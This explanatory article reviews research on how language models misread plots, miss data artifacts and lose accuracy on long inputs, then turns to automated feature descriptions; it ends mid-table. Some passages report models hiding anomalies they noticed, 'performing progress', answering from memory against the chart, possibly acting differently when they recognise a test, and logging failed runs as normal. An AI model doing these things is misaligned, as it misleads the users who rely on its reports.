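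Extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before answering, had similar results. When Altman and Couch combined it with the memo and allowed 2,000 tokens, it helped with the invented data but not with the famous datasets. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% and then lowered it again. Cropping and zooming with tools kept helping for as long as the model continued, but o4-mini used its tools on only 30% of the questions and usually answered straight away.

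The second copy of the model described the plots well, but this hardly improved the final answers because the first copy questioned or ignored the descriptions. Altman and Couch also tried starting the model's own answer with the correct description and having the model continue from there. Scores rose, but mostly because the grading gave credit for the inserted text, which the model then contradicted. Tests that insert text this way should grade only what the model adds.

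Explicit instructions work better on some models than on others. Lee and colleagues measured this with an index that compares two ratios, V and F, for each question. V is how often the model follows a chart that contradicts the facts, divided by how often it reads the same chart correctly with neutral labels. F is how often the model gives the true fact despite the chart, divided by how often it does so without a chart. All four rates include a correction for guessing. The index is (V − F) / (V + F), averaged over the questions. It runs from −1 for a model that always gives the true fact to +1 for one that always follows the chart.

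An instruction to treat the chart as the truth significantly raised the index for 12 of the 15 models. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's index from 0.67 to 0.91, while an instruction to put facts first lowered it to −0.50. GPT-5.5 followed the instruction to put facts first, but the instruction to trust the chart had no detectable effect on it. On a question about the revenues of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 followed the chart 97% of the time without any instruction, but only 29% of the time when told to trust the chart.

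Telling the two larger Qwen models to put facts first had the opposite effect and made them follow the chart more. With the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B's typical answer grew from 7 tokens to 212 and began by going through the chart's values. Lee and colleagues think this longer description brought out visual evidence that the short answer had skipped. If so, it worked for much the same reason as the memo. Getting a model to write down what the plot shows before it answers seems more dependable than telling it which source to trust.

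Posit also reports that three of four Claude models scored higher on the invented data with its own product, Posit Assistant, than with the bare test setup. Posit attributes this to the assistant's instructions in general, without isolating which part helps, and has a commercial interest in the result.

### From 9% to 73%

Newer models have improved the scores far more than any remedy did. The table lists each model that set a record on the altered famous datasets, according to Posit.

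| Model | Released | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The original design has 11 altered datasets with three runs each, and every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 33. The difference between 67% and 73% is therefore only two runs, which doesn't show which model is better. The overall rise, from 3 correct runs to 24, is far too large to be due to chance.

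The score for Fable 5, the last model in Posit's published record, also understates the model's ability. Anthropic's software passes some requests about biology and other sensitive subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and it had done so in almost all the cases counted as Fable 5's failures. Posit still considers the score below human level, because it expects a human data scientist to get nearly everything right.

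Another possible explanation for the rise is that newer models saw the test in training, since Posit has published the benchmark, the transcripts and several articles about it. A short request to plot mtcars, followed by a strange result, is also easy to recognize as a test, and a model that recognizes it may behave differently than it would with a real user.

Later experiments by Posit make this less likely to be the main explanation. Its staff put similarly misleading data into longer, more realistic sessions, and the trick that had worked a year earlier mostly failed there too. In another test, the model itself carried out a transformation that should have reversed the relationship, and Posit secretly changed the plot back to show the original one. Models reliably remarked that the plot looked as if nothing had changed, although the staff had expected this test to be harder because the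 model had just done something with an obvious effect.

In the reversed test, the model has just transformed a column, so it has a particular reason to check whether the transformation worked. A model that plots a familiar dataset has no reason to suspect anything. The longer sessions are therefore better evidence that models now notice contradictions on their own, though the contradictions in them are fairly blatant. On Posit's follow-up benchmark, bluffbench2, models still miss most subtle signs of faulty data.

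The results of Lee and colleagues also suggest that the problem isn't solved. Several of the recent models they tested still answered from memory when the chart showed something else, even though they could read the chart. Researchers with thousands of plots may keep costs down by using quick answers at a low level of reasoning, which makes this error likely.

### When prior knowledge should count

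A model needs its prior knowledge to analyze data well. Altman and Couch make this point about their own remedy, noting that an assistant can't disregard axis labels and context in general because the analysis often depends on them. Prior knowledge also helps reveal errors. A point at zero is unremarkable when the columns are named "x" and "y", but if the column is horsepower, a zero for a working car must be a mistake, and an analyst has to know what horsepower is to see that.

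A model can be right to give weight to its expectations even when a plot seems to contradict them. Suppose that one in a thousand copies of mtcars has a reversed horsepower column, and that a model reads the direction of a trend correctly 95% of the time. In a thousand copies, it will read the trend as rising about 51 times. About 50 of those will be misreadings of normal data, and one will be the real reversal. A rising reading therefore has only about a 2% chance of being correct, so there is good reason to doubt it.

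The model still has no reason to say it saw a falling trend. The user asked what the plot shows, and a model that doubts its reading can look again or compute the correlation. If the computation gives the wrong sign only once in 10,000 times, independently of how the model read the plot, a positive result raises the chance of a real reversal from about 2% to more than 99%. The current bluffbench setup gives models only a plotting tool, so they can't compute the correlation there, but an agent that runs code can do it in one line.

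The starting odds also depend on the dataset. One in a thousand may be too high for a famous dataset that thousands of people have used without finding a problem. It is far too low for a researcher's own measurements, because recording errors are common and researchers often collect data to test whether the usual belief holds. A model that applies the same confidence to new data as to textbook facts will repeat the textbook answer even when the plot contradicts it.

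The error is to replace what the plot shows with what the model expects, without telling the user. A good answer to the altered car data would state that miles per gallon rises with horsepower in this plot, the reverse of the usual relationship, and that one car has a horsepower of zero, so the column needs checking. This answer is useful whether the data are wrong, the plotting code is wrong or the surprising pattern is real.

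The same applies to the 144 attention heads. If the researcher had trained GPT-2 further and head 11 in layer 4 no longer attended to the previous token, a model trained on online discussions of this head might still report the old behavior. The researcher can label the plots with arbitrary codes and ask about them before revealing which heads they belong to and asking whether anything is unexpected.

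## Anomalies nobody asked about

A model can describe a plot correctly and still leave out something important. For example, it may correctly list twelve attention plots without mentioning that they are copies of one picture, and the researcher may then count one head twelve times.

Omissions are harder to catch than wrong statements. A researcher who reads in a model's output that miles per gallon falls with horsepower knows what to check. To find something the model left out, the researcher has to go through the data again, which is the work they wanted to hand over.

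Faulty data also rarely cause an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes tests in which five agents received faulty responses from their tools. All five did worst when the fault was silent, meaning that the response was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The best agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, scored 29 out of 40 on silent faults and 76 out of 80 on the rest. When the user asked for India's current population, three of the five gave the figure from a 2011 census, although the tool's response included the year.

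Even an obvious anomaly can go unreported. *Agon* (2026), which describes an automated research system, reports that the system recorded all 1,280 attempts by a trained control program as normal completions, although the program never touched its target object. The agent also accepted robot runs as valid even though videos showed the grippers closing on empty air.

### The gorilla in the dataset

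People also miss things in data. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day. A plot of steps against BMI showed a picture of a waving gorilla.

Yanai and Lercher asked one group of students to test three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether it could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the dataset.

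Of the 19 students with a hypothesis, 5 found the gorilla (26%), compared with 9 of the 14 without one (64%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. By the percentages, they were about two and a half times as likely.

The result is shaky because the study had only 33 students. Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau, finds the data about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. The factor drops to three if the analysis allows for an effect in either direction. The size of the effect is also uncertain, and could be anywhere from tiny to massive.

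The students who missed the gorilla may not have had it in front of them. Those with hypotheses very often skipped the plot, since they could answer their three questions without one. The study is better evidence that a specific question changes what people look at than that it makes them overlook what they see. An earlier experiment with radiologists is stronger evidence of overlooking. While searching lung scans for small nodules, 83% of them failed to report a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and many of those had looked straight at it.

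Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) object in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that the gorilla has no bearing on a question about health. They compare the students to a meteorologist who misses a gorilla-shaped cloud. They also argue that nobody explores data without some expectation of what might matter, so even the "hypothesis-free" group had hypotheses. The second point seems right, but the cloud comparison is weak. Measurements of real people wouldn't form a gorilla, so the picture shows that somebody made up the data, and any correlation computed from them isn't evidence about health.

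### Models and the gorilla in 2025

Two bloggers tested language models on the gorilla data in early 2025. Their tests consist of a few conversations, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they used.

*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the open question without hypotheses. GPT-4o drew the scatterplot and reported no strong correlation, while Claude reported weak negative correlations for both sexes. Neither mentioned anything strange about the shape. When the author uploaded the scatterplot as an image, GPT-4o remarked on an "artistic pattern" and Claude concluded that the data were probably artificial, but neither recognized the gorilla.

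The models had probably not seen their own plots at first. Claude had written code for a dashboard that the user's browser displayed, and a model that writes such code doesn't automatically receive an image of the result. The prompt also told both models to assume that steps and BMI were normally distributed, which gave them less reason to check.

*OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset* (2025) describes a similar result from OpenAI's data-analysis feature. The feature drew the gorilla without remarking on it and reported a highly significant difference in BMI between men and women. When asked directly about the gorilla in the chart, it took the word figuratively. The author admits to some cherry-picking and adds that many human analysts might fail the same task.

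### Artifacts in an ordinary session

By mid-2026 the best models did well on bluffbench, Posit's test of misreported trends, but *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (2026) points out that the setup was contrived. The models had no standing instructions and had to interpret each plot as soon as they had drawn it. A real coding agent may have tens of thousands of tokens of instructions in its context and be in the middle of another task.

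Posit published a successor, bluffbench2, in July 2026 (described in Altman and Couch, 2026, *AI Newsletter*). The model acts as an agent in a data-analysis program and can run R code. It first handles a few short requests unrelated to the test, such as summarizing a column. Some messages include the automatic reminders that coding agents normally receive. Then the user asks for a particular plot, for example BMI against cholesterol.

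The returned picture contains an artifact that could plausibly occur in real data. In the cholesterol example, someone has used a formula to fill in one study site's values, so about thirty points lie exactly on a straight line through an otherwise messy cloud. Other artifacts come from stuck sensors, swapped columns, mixed units, two tables merged incorrectly, or repeated measurements of the same subject that look independent.

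The user doesn't ask whether anything is wrong. A model gets a full point if it mentions the artifact in its first reply. If it doesn't, the user asks something like "what do you see in the plot?", and the model gets half a point if it mentions the artifact then.

The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%, and no OpenAI model scored above 10%. Artifacts mentioned only after the follow-up question earned half a point, so a model could score 16% by mentioning 16 artifacts in 100 without being asked, or 32 only after the question. Either way, the best models failed to mention roughly two thirds or more of the artifacts, even when the user asked what they saw.

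These scores don't measure how often models miss problems in everyday data, because the artifacts are deliberately subtle. An earlier version of the cholesterol plot had about fifty points on the line, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently reported them. Altman and Couch say that models generally tend to mention artifacts once they are a bit more obvious.

The bluffbench2 write-up also says that models lag behind human data scientists, but it gives no scores for people. It suggests that only an attentive analyst would excel at the benchmark. That may well be true, but human performance is worth measuring, given the students and radiologists who missed a gorilla. The models' scores may also be out of date, since scores on the original bluffbench rose quickly.

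### Fitted lines

The models in bluffbench2 sometimes added a fitted line with a shaded uncertainty band to a scatterplot, although the user had asked only for the data. When they did, they were much less likely to notice the artifact. Claude Fable 5 got about a quarter of the plots right without a fitted line and none with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from about a quarter to less than a tenth, and nearly every other model also did worse.

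In the cholesterol plot, the filled-in points lie on a straight line through the cloud, so a fitted line running close to them can hide them or make them look like part of the drawing. A fitted line may also shift attention from the points to the trend, because readers may feel they already have the answer to the question the plot was meant to prompt.

The models chose when to add a line, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. Lines are common on scatterplots and rare on bar charts, and the artifacts in scatterplots may be harder to spot anyway. Posit could test the effect of the line by showing models the same plots with and without it. In the meantime, it takes almost no effort to tell an agent to plot the raw data first, which Altman and Couch already consider good practice.

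### Poor vision or a habit of moving on

Altman and Couch offer two explanations for the low scores. Models may see differently from people and be unable to make out the subtler artifacts. They may also tend to "perform progress", presenting the analysis as going smoothly instead of stopping when something looks odd.

They lean toward vision as the explanation, because models do mention more obvious artifacts unprompted in the same kind of session. This evidence is weaker than it looks. A habit of moving on would produce the same result, just as a hurried analyst mentions a glaring problem but skips a faint one. The half points are stronger evidence. If the models had seen the artifacts and not mentioned them, the follow-up question should have brought out most of them, and it didn't.

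There is good evidence that models leave out other kinds of anomaly that they are able to report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and a second finding that could be life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the second one nearly every time. When asked instead for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. The descriptions were text, so poor vision can't explain the omissions.

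Shin also pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image.

A request about one nodule is also a request to leave other things out, so some of these omissions come from following the request. Models differ a lot in how strictly they keep to it. In a smaller test with newer models, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when the request was about the nodule, although only a few of its answers to the detailed work-up request were usable. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in at least 83% of cases, even when told to report only the nodule. Answer length also seems to matter. When Shin asked a single narrow question, the answers averaged 189 characters and nearly all left out the second finding, whereas answers to the open request averaged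 1,770 characters.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models detect problems without reporting them. It tested models on requests that conflicted with the accompanying picture in a way the user hadn't mentioned. The models often identified the conflict in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. When required to ask a clarifying question first, o3 and GPT-4o were right more than 94% of the time.

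Long investigations seem to add to the difficulty. *InquiTree* (2026) reports an experiment in which research agents occasionally received a plausible but fake result and could respond by repeating the study. Many models were only about as good as chance at telling fake results from real ones in isolation, and they could do even worse during an ongoing investigation. The paper suggests that agents prioritize a coherent story over vigilance, which is close to what Altman and Couch mean by performing progress.

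None of these experiments used faint artifacts in plots, so they don't overturn Altman and Couch's reading of their own test. Vision is probably the main limit in bluffbench2, and habit matters more for anomalies that a model can easily see. To separate the two directly, one could show the bluffbench2 plots to a fresh copy of the model, with no earlier session, and ask what looks odd. If the fresh copy finds an anomaly that the agent left out, vision can't explain the omission.

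Even if poor vision explains why the agent in bluffbench2 misses anomalies in plots, it can also check the data in R. In the cholesterol example, it could compute the correlation between BMI and cholesterol separately for each study site. For the filled-in site, the correlation would be exactly 1 or −1, which doesn't happen with real patients. Running such a check without being asked is a matter of habit, and models aren't reliable at handling faulty data even when no plot is involved. On the 2,980 table questions in *RADAR* (2025), leading models of the time did decently with clean tables but significantly worse with tables that had planted missing values, outliers or contradictions.

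### The price of asking for anomalies

The obvious remedy is to ask the model to look for anomalies. Shin had GPT-4o-mini write reports on the nodule in 24 of the radiology cases, and it left out the second finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the same descriptions with an open instruction to flag anything critical that was missing, and it identified the omitted finding in all 24 cases.

Open-ended questions can also lead to false alarms. The same reviewer raised an alert in 3 of 24 cases that had no second finding, though none of the three alerts described a nonexistent acute condition. GPT-4o did worse with images. When Shin asked it to describe everything in the chest images, including anything unexpected or artificial, it reported an artificial object in 36% of those that had none. The Claude models did so in at most 18%.

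Scores on bluffbench2 count only the artifacts a model finds, so they don't measure false alarms. *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark of 203 life-science tasks, pairs data that contain planted defects with matched clean versions, so researchers can count false alarms as well as misses. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, also distinguish discovering a hazard in the data from handling it properly once the agent knows about it.

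## Reading many plots and long records at once

A model that sees one plot per request can't notice that twelve of the 144 attention plots are copies of each other. It has to compare plots to find copies or a trend from the early layers to the late ones. The simplest way to let it do so is to send all the plots in one request.

Current context windows can hold many plots or long records at once. A plot of 1,920 by 1,440 pixels uses 3,588 tokens on recent Claude models, so 144 of them use about 517,000. According to the website Agentpedia, Claude Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens, enough for about 270 such plots or 100 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic no longer charged a premium for long requests to two of its models. OpenAI still charged more for requests over 272,000 tokens, and Google for those over 200,000,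 so many small requests could cost less than one large one.

### Finding one item or using all of them

To answer a question about head 11 in layer 4, the model needs only one of the 144 plots. Counting the heads that attend mainly to the previous token takes 144 judgments, and a single error makes the count wrong. Looking for identical plots means comparing 10,296 pairs.

The most common test of long context windows is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. A near-perfect score shows that the model can find a single item, but not that it can compare or count many. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested retrieval, combining evidence and multi-step tracking separately in one model. The model retrieved planted facts perfectly from texts of up to 28,000 tokens and combined separate pieces of evidence with at least 90% accuracy.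 When it had to track something through six dependent steps, its accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

Stronger models show a similar gap at much greater lengths. In the GraphWalks test, the model reads a long list of links between coded points. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on a million-token list when it only had to name the points that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow links outward step by step, its score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. A longer list also describes a larger network, so the drop reflects a harder task as well as a longer input.

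### The effect of length alone

In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tried to separate the effect of input length from that of question difficulty by keeping the questions the same and adding text around the answer. They tested 18 models current in mid-2025. Their company, Chroma, works on retrieval for AI applications, so it benefits if people send models selected passages instead of everything.

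In the experiment closest to ordinary use, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. Each prompt had two versions, one with only the relevant passages (about 300 tokens on average) and one with a long chat history (about 113,000 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, and a gap remained even when models could reason before answering.

The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they often declined to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history gave no dates for a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. If a researcher asks a model whether a long log contains any errors, a "no" is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

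The researchers also hid single sentences in essays and papers. As the text got longer, accuracy fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. Adding one near miss, such as advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate, also lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Sets of research plots may be especially hard because most attention grids look much alike and can act as near misses for one another.

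All the models got worse even at copying as the text grew. They had to reproduce a text of 25 to 10,000 words in which every word but one was the same, and some wrote words that weren't in it. But in the copying test the output grows along with the input, and in the chat experiment the long version adds a search that the short one doesn't need. The experiment with hidden sentences is therefore the clearest evidence that longer input alone makes models perform worse.

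### Position in the input

Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, placed a document with the answer among about 20,000 tokens of other documents on similar topics. They varied that document's position and length, and tested seven models on biomedical, general-knowledge and mathematical questions. Because one document always held the whole answer, the experiment tests whether models find and use a single piece of evidence, although the paper presents it as a test of combining evidence.

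Accuracy was lowest when the document containing the answer was short. On the biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 96% correctly when it saw only the short document. When that document was mixed in with others, accuracy was 94% if it came first and 33% if it was near the end. With a longer version of the document, which added a database query and its results, accuracy was 84% at the start and 65% near the end. In an agent's log, a one-line warning is the kind of evidence most at risk of being missed.

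Other experiments found much weaker position effects. Hong and colleagues tried 11 positions for their hidden sentences and saw no notable difference, though in the copying task models placed the odd word most accurately when it came early. Bianchi and colleagues surrounded the answer with documents chosen to resemble it, which may explain part of the disagreement, and the models also differed. A researcher can't assume that the last plots in a request get less attention, but can send the same plots in reverse order and see whether the answer changes.

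### Counting and combining

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions whose answers depend on many items. Some questions are about collections of short texts, such as how many messages are spam. Others are about transcripts of a role-playing show, such as how often the players cast a spell. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens, even though a count that was off by one still earned three quarters of a point on the short texts.

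To check whether the models were misjudging individual texts, the researchers wrote the correct label next to each one. The models then had little to do except pick out the relevant items and count them. The scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in combining the items. GPT-5's score fell by about 16 points when it could search a transcript in up to five steps instead of reading it whole.

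Some low scores came from missing answers. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions about short texts, often because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them, compared with 83% for GPT-5, but it was right more often when it answered. A researcher may prefer a missing answer to a confident wrong count.

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, compared how models handle items in batches and one at a time. They collected simple items, such as movie reviews to classify or numbers to label odd or even, and kept only those that all 16 models got right individually. Then they put 2 to 2,000 of these items into one request and asked for a total. Accuracy fell slightly at around 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200. At 1,000 items, no model gave the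 right total more than 40% of the time.

The number of items mattered more than the number of tokens. Padding each item with irrelevant sentences more than doubled the length of the input but barely changed the results. Shuffling the items also made little difference.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for many uses. A total of 601 instead of 600 counts as a failure, though it would rarely mislead anyone. The models could write at most 20,000 tokens, or ten per item in the largest batches, which may explain part of the drop in performance. But some errors were large. When the models had to list an answer for every item, Grok 4 Fast got an average of 117 items wrong per failed run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got five or six wrong.

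In 171 of 4,620 runs, almost all with 500 items or more, the model listed answers for only the first items and left out the rest. It suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those runs. These omissions were rare and were visible in the lists, but a researcher who asks only for a total can't tell when it covers just the beginning of the data.

### Sets of charts and photographs

No public benchmark appears to test whether models can find patterns across hundreds of research plots. *ChartDiff* (2026) has 8,541 pairs of charts and tests whether models can describe how the charts in a pair differ, so each task involves only two charts. *MMLongCite* (2025) builds much longer image inputs by placing a few relevant images among many irrelevant ones, so a model can ignore most of the images.

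*LongChart VQA* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest chart sets, with 3 to 18 synthetic charts each. Ten models answered the same questions twice, once with only the charts they needed to calculate the answer and once with additional charts that showed the intermediate results. Nine of the ten did better with the additional charts. On questions that took five steps of calculation, average accuracy was 34% with the smaller set and 54% with the larger one. At this scale, having to calculate intermediate results reduced accuracy more than having to read extra charts. The test doesn't show what happens with 144 charts, and it mostly used small or inexpensive models.

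Results with photographs are less encouraging. Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026), in *More Images, More Problems?*, asked three older open models to count objects in sets of 2 to 35 photographs. Accuracy fell sharply when the same number of objects was spread over more photographs. Merging neighboring image tokens, which made the input four to eight times shorter, improved accuracy. One model did best when the whole set took up about as many tokens as one or two images normally do. The researchers conclude that these models work mainly as single-image models and may rely on a few of the pictures.

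Input length harmed these models' performance more than the number of images did. Chen and colleagues found the reverse for text, but the models differ so much that the results may not conflict. Shrinking plots to shorten the input also removes detail.

A model may also invent a regularity across panels. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the errors described so far make it plausible. Just as models often missed the odd cell in the dot grids of Vo and colleagues, a model given a layer with eleven clear diagonals might report twelve. A model that relies on a few of the plots could also present its description of them as a summary of all 144.

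### Long sessions

An agent's input grows as plots, tables and error messages accumulate in the conversation. In June 2026, Posit wrote that even the strongest models still had trouble noticing counterintuitive patterns in long, messy sessions. But in July, it reported that its old method of fooling models by contradicting their expectations mostly failed, even in longer sessions.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of pattern. The trick reverses or bends a whole trend, which is hard to miss, whereas the artifacts that models missed in bluffbench2 were faint. Posit based its June remark on its own experience and on tests it hadn't yet released, and the wording covers both kinds of pattern. The July results are better evidence for reversed trends.

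Neither statement shows that longer sessions cause the misses. The bluffbench2 sessions include only a few unrelated requests before the important plot, whereas Posit notes that a real agent may interpret plots hundreds of turns into a conversation. A direct test would show a model the same plot in two separate sessions, once in the first turn and once after 200 turns of other work.

There is better evidence that agents' records become harder to use as they grow. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested how well the model Qwen3-32B counted events in records of agents' actions. On 20 records that fit in its context window, accuracy fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53. Across the whole test, the model got 49% right when it read the records directly, partly because every record of software work was too long to fit and lost some of its content. A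 memory system that computed the tallies raised accuracy to 94%. Another system used its counter only when a question contained certain keywords. On one set of records, that system was right every time when the question used "how many times" and 47% of the time when the question used "how often".

Users can also lose track of findings, since an agent produces results faster than a person can absorb them. Altman and Couch describe a log that Posit added to its assistant in July 2026. It lists what the agent has explored fully or partly, with the findings and links to the code behind them. The log helps people find earlier results and helps guard against the agent forgetting insights, but the agent writes it, so it won't include anomalies the agent missed.

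### Three ways to read the 144 plots

Of the three approaches, only sending all 144 plots in one request lets the model compare the pictures themselves. It might notice the twelve copies, or that diagonals are more common in some layers than in others. But the models Chen and colleagues tested were starting to lose accuracy at around this batch size, on much simpler items. The model may leave out heads, describe a few plots as if they were typical, or miss the gap in head 11's line among so many similar grids. Asking for an entry for every head, with its layer and number, at least makes missing heads visible.

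The researcher can instead send 144 separate requests, each with the same form to fill in. The form might have fields for which diagonal is brightest, in roughly what share of the rows, where the line breaks, and whether anything else looks odd. At the $10 per million tokens that Posit lists for Claude Fable 5, the images cost about $5 whether the researcher sends them together or separately. Repeating 300 tokens of instructions 144 times adds 43 cents.

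If the model misreads one plot in twenty, about seven forms will be wrong, but the researcher can check any form against its plot. The model can't detect the copies from any single request, and the forms leave out anything they have no field for, unless the model adds it unprompted. Code should do the counting afterward. Giving models the correct labels barely helped them in *Oolong*, so asking a model to total all 144 completed forms in a new request would bring back much of the original problem.

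A numerical summary is the most reliable way to find a pattern that the researcher can define, such as a high average weight on the previous token. In *Agents for correct transparent and reproducible data analysis*, Couch and Altman (2026) argue for using code rather than having a model read a data file as text, because anyone can inspect and rerun the code, while the model's reading would probably differ each time.

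The averages would hide the gap in head 11's line. They would also hide the copied pictures, because the bug is in the plotting script and the weights are intact. Comparing the image files byte by byte would quickly find exact copies, but only if someone thought to do it.

The approaches work better in combination. The researcher can first compute the averages and draw them as a single 12 by 12 grid, with one cell per head. The model can then compare layers in one image without estimating and keeping track of 144 values, much as the extra charts helped in the test by Xiao and colleagues. Separate requests can cover individual plots, including some with unremarkable averages, because a plot with an ordinary average can still contain an unusual pattern. A final request can show a few plots side by side where the forms or the numbers disagree.

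## Describing what a network's internal features respond to

A researcher can look at a plot for each of 144 attention heads, but a sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features in a network, too many to examine one by one. For each feature, the researcher has only a record of the words at which it was active, and how strongly. Language models turn these records into short descriptions, such as "the phrase 'so far'".

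### From passages to a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that later work builds on and applied it to neurons, the individual units of a network. GPT-4 read passages in which a GPT-2 neuron was active and described what they had in common. GPT-4 then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each word. The description's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Researchers call this scoring method simulation. According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, the company released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2.

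*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions of what neurons respond to and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons causally affect how the network handles the concepts named in the descriptions.

Simulation is expensive because the model has to predict a value for every word. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, and released a library that could do the job for $1,300. The library is now called Delphi, and many researchers use it as their baseline. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

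1. Software runs the network and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, it picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, puts markers around the active words and lists how strong the activity was.
3. A language model, the explainer, reads the 40 passages and writes a short description.
4. Another model, the scorer, sees only the description and a mix of passages, and predicts which of them make the feature active.
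5. Software compares the predictions with the record. The result is an explanation score.

Checking descriptions costs far more than generating them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an open model can describe a million features for about $200, but that scoring those descriptions with both of Delphi's main methods would cost over $12,000.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words in each passage are the ones that fit the description.

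Delphi's instructions to the scorer include a small example of detection, in which the scorer uses a feature's description to pick the passages where the feature is active. The description is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". Of the five passages, one mentions a tight end, one a defensive end, and one a tackle and a guard, while two have nothing to do with football. According to the answer key, the feature is active in the tight end passage and the tackle and guard passage. A scorer that takes the description strictly picks only the tight end passage and gets four of the five right, or 80%. A scorer that accepts any football position correctly adds the tackle and guard passage but wrongly adds the defensive end passage, so it also gets 80%.

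In the fuzzing example, three of the five passages are marked correctly: on "tight end", on "running backs" and "end", and on "line", "tackle" and "guard". The other two are marked on irrelevant words such as "about" and "to the". The strict scorer accepts only the first passage, so it judges three of the five correctly (60%), while the lenient one gets all five right. The score therefore depends on both the description and how strictly the scorer interprets it.

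Real tests use more passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 in which the feature was active and 100 in which it was not, so guessing gives about 50%. They recommend using more than one kind of score, because each misses different errors. They described one feature as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, and this description scored 90% on fuzzing but only 43% on detection. The description identifies which words matter but is too vague about the passages in which they matter.

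Neither score reliably catches descriptions that are slightly too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" would also cover "bus stop" and "stop sign", where the feature is inactive. But most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, and the passages without activity are a random sample, so few of them contain "stop" and the broad description would lose hardly any points on detection.

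### The strongest examples are the tidiest

If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens, an explainer that reads 40 examples covers 0.4% of them. The 40 strongest examples aren't typical, though they are the obvious ones to choose. In a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the strongest activations often look clean and suggest one coherent pattern, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier.

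Paulo and colleagues show how the choice of examples changes a description. Given only the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer described it as the concept of a buffer. Given examples from the whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 74% to 93%. For another feature, the wider sample lowered the score from 89% to 54%, barely better than guessing, as the description changed from a clear one about food and leftovers to a vague one about prepositions, articles and possession.

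On average, the wider sample led to higher scores. Part of that advantage comes from the test, because the scoring passages also cover the whole range of strengths.

It isn't clear how much of the weak activity a description should cover. EleutherAI suspects that weak activations have less to do with what the feature represents, and the 98% figure counts faint and strong activations equally. The tidy description may be enough for someone who uses a feature only above a high threshold, but someone who wants to know why a feature was active in one particular conversation will usually be looking at a weak activation.

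### Nineteen failures in fifty

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's descriptions of the first 50 features from an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They required each description to cover most of the feature's activity, stay within one or two sentences, hold in edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect of the feature on the network's output. Nineteen of the 50 descriptions did not meet these requirements.

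| Problem | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
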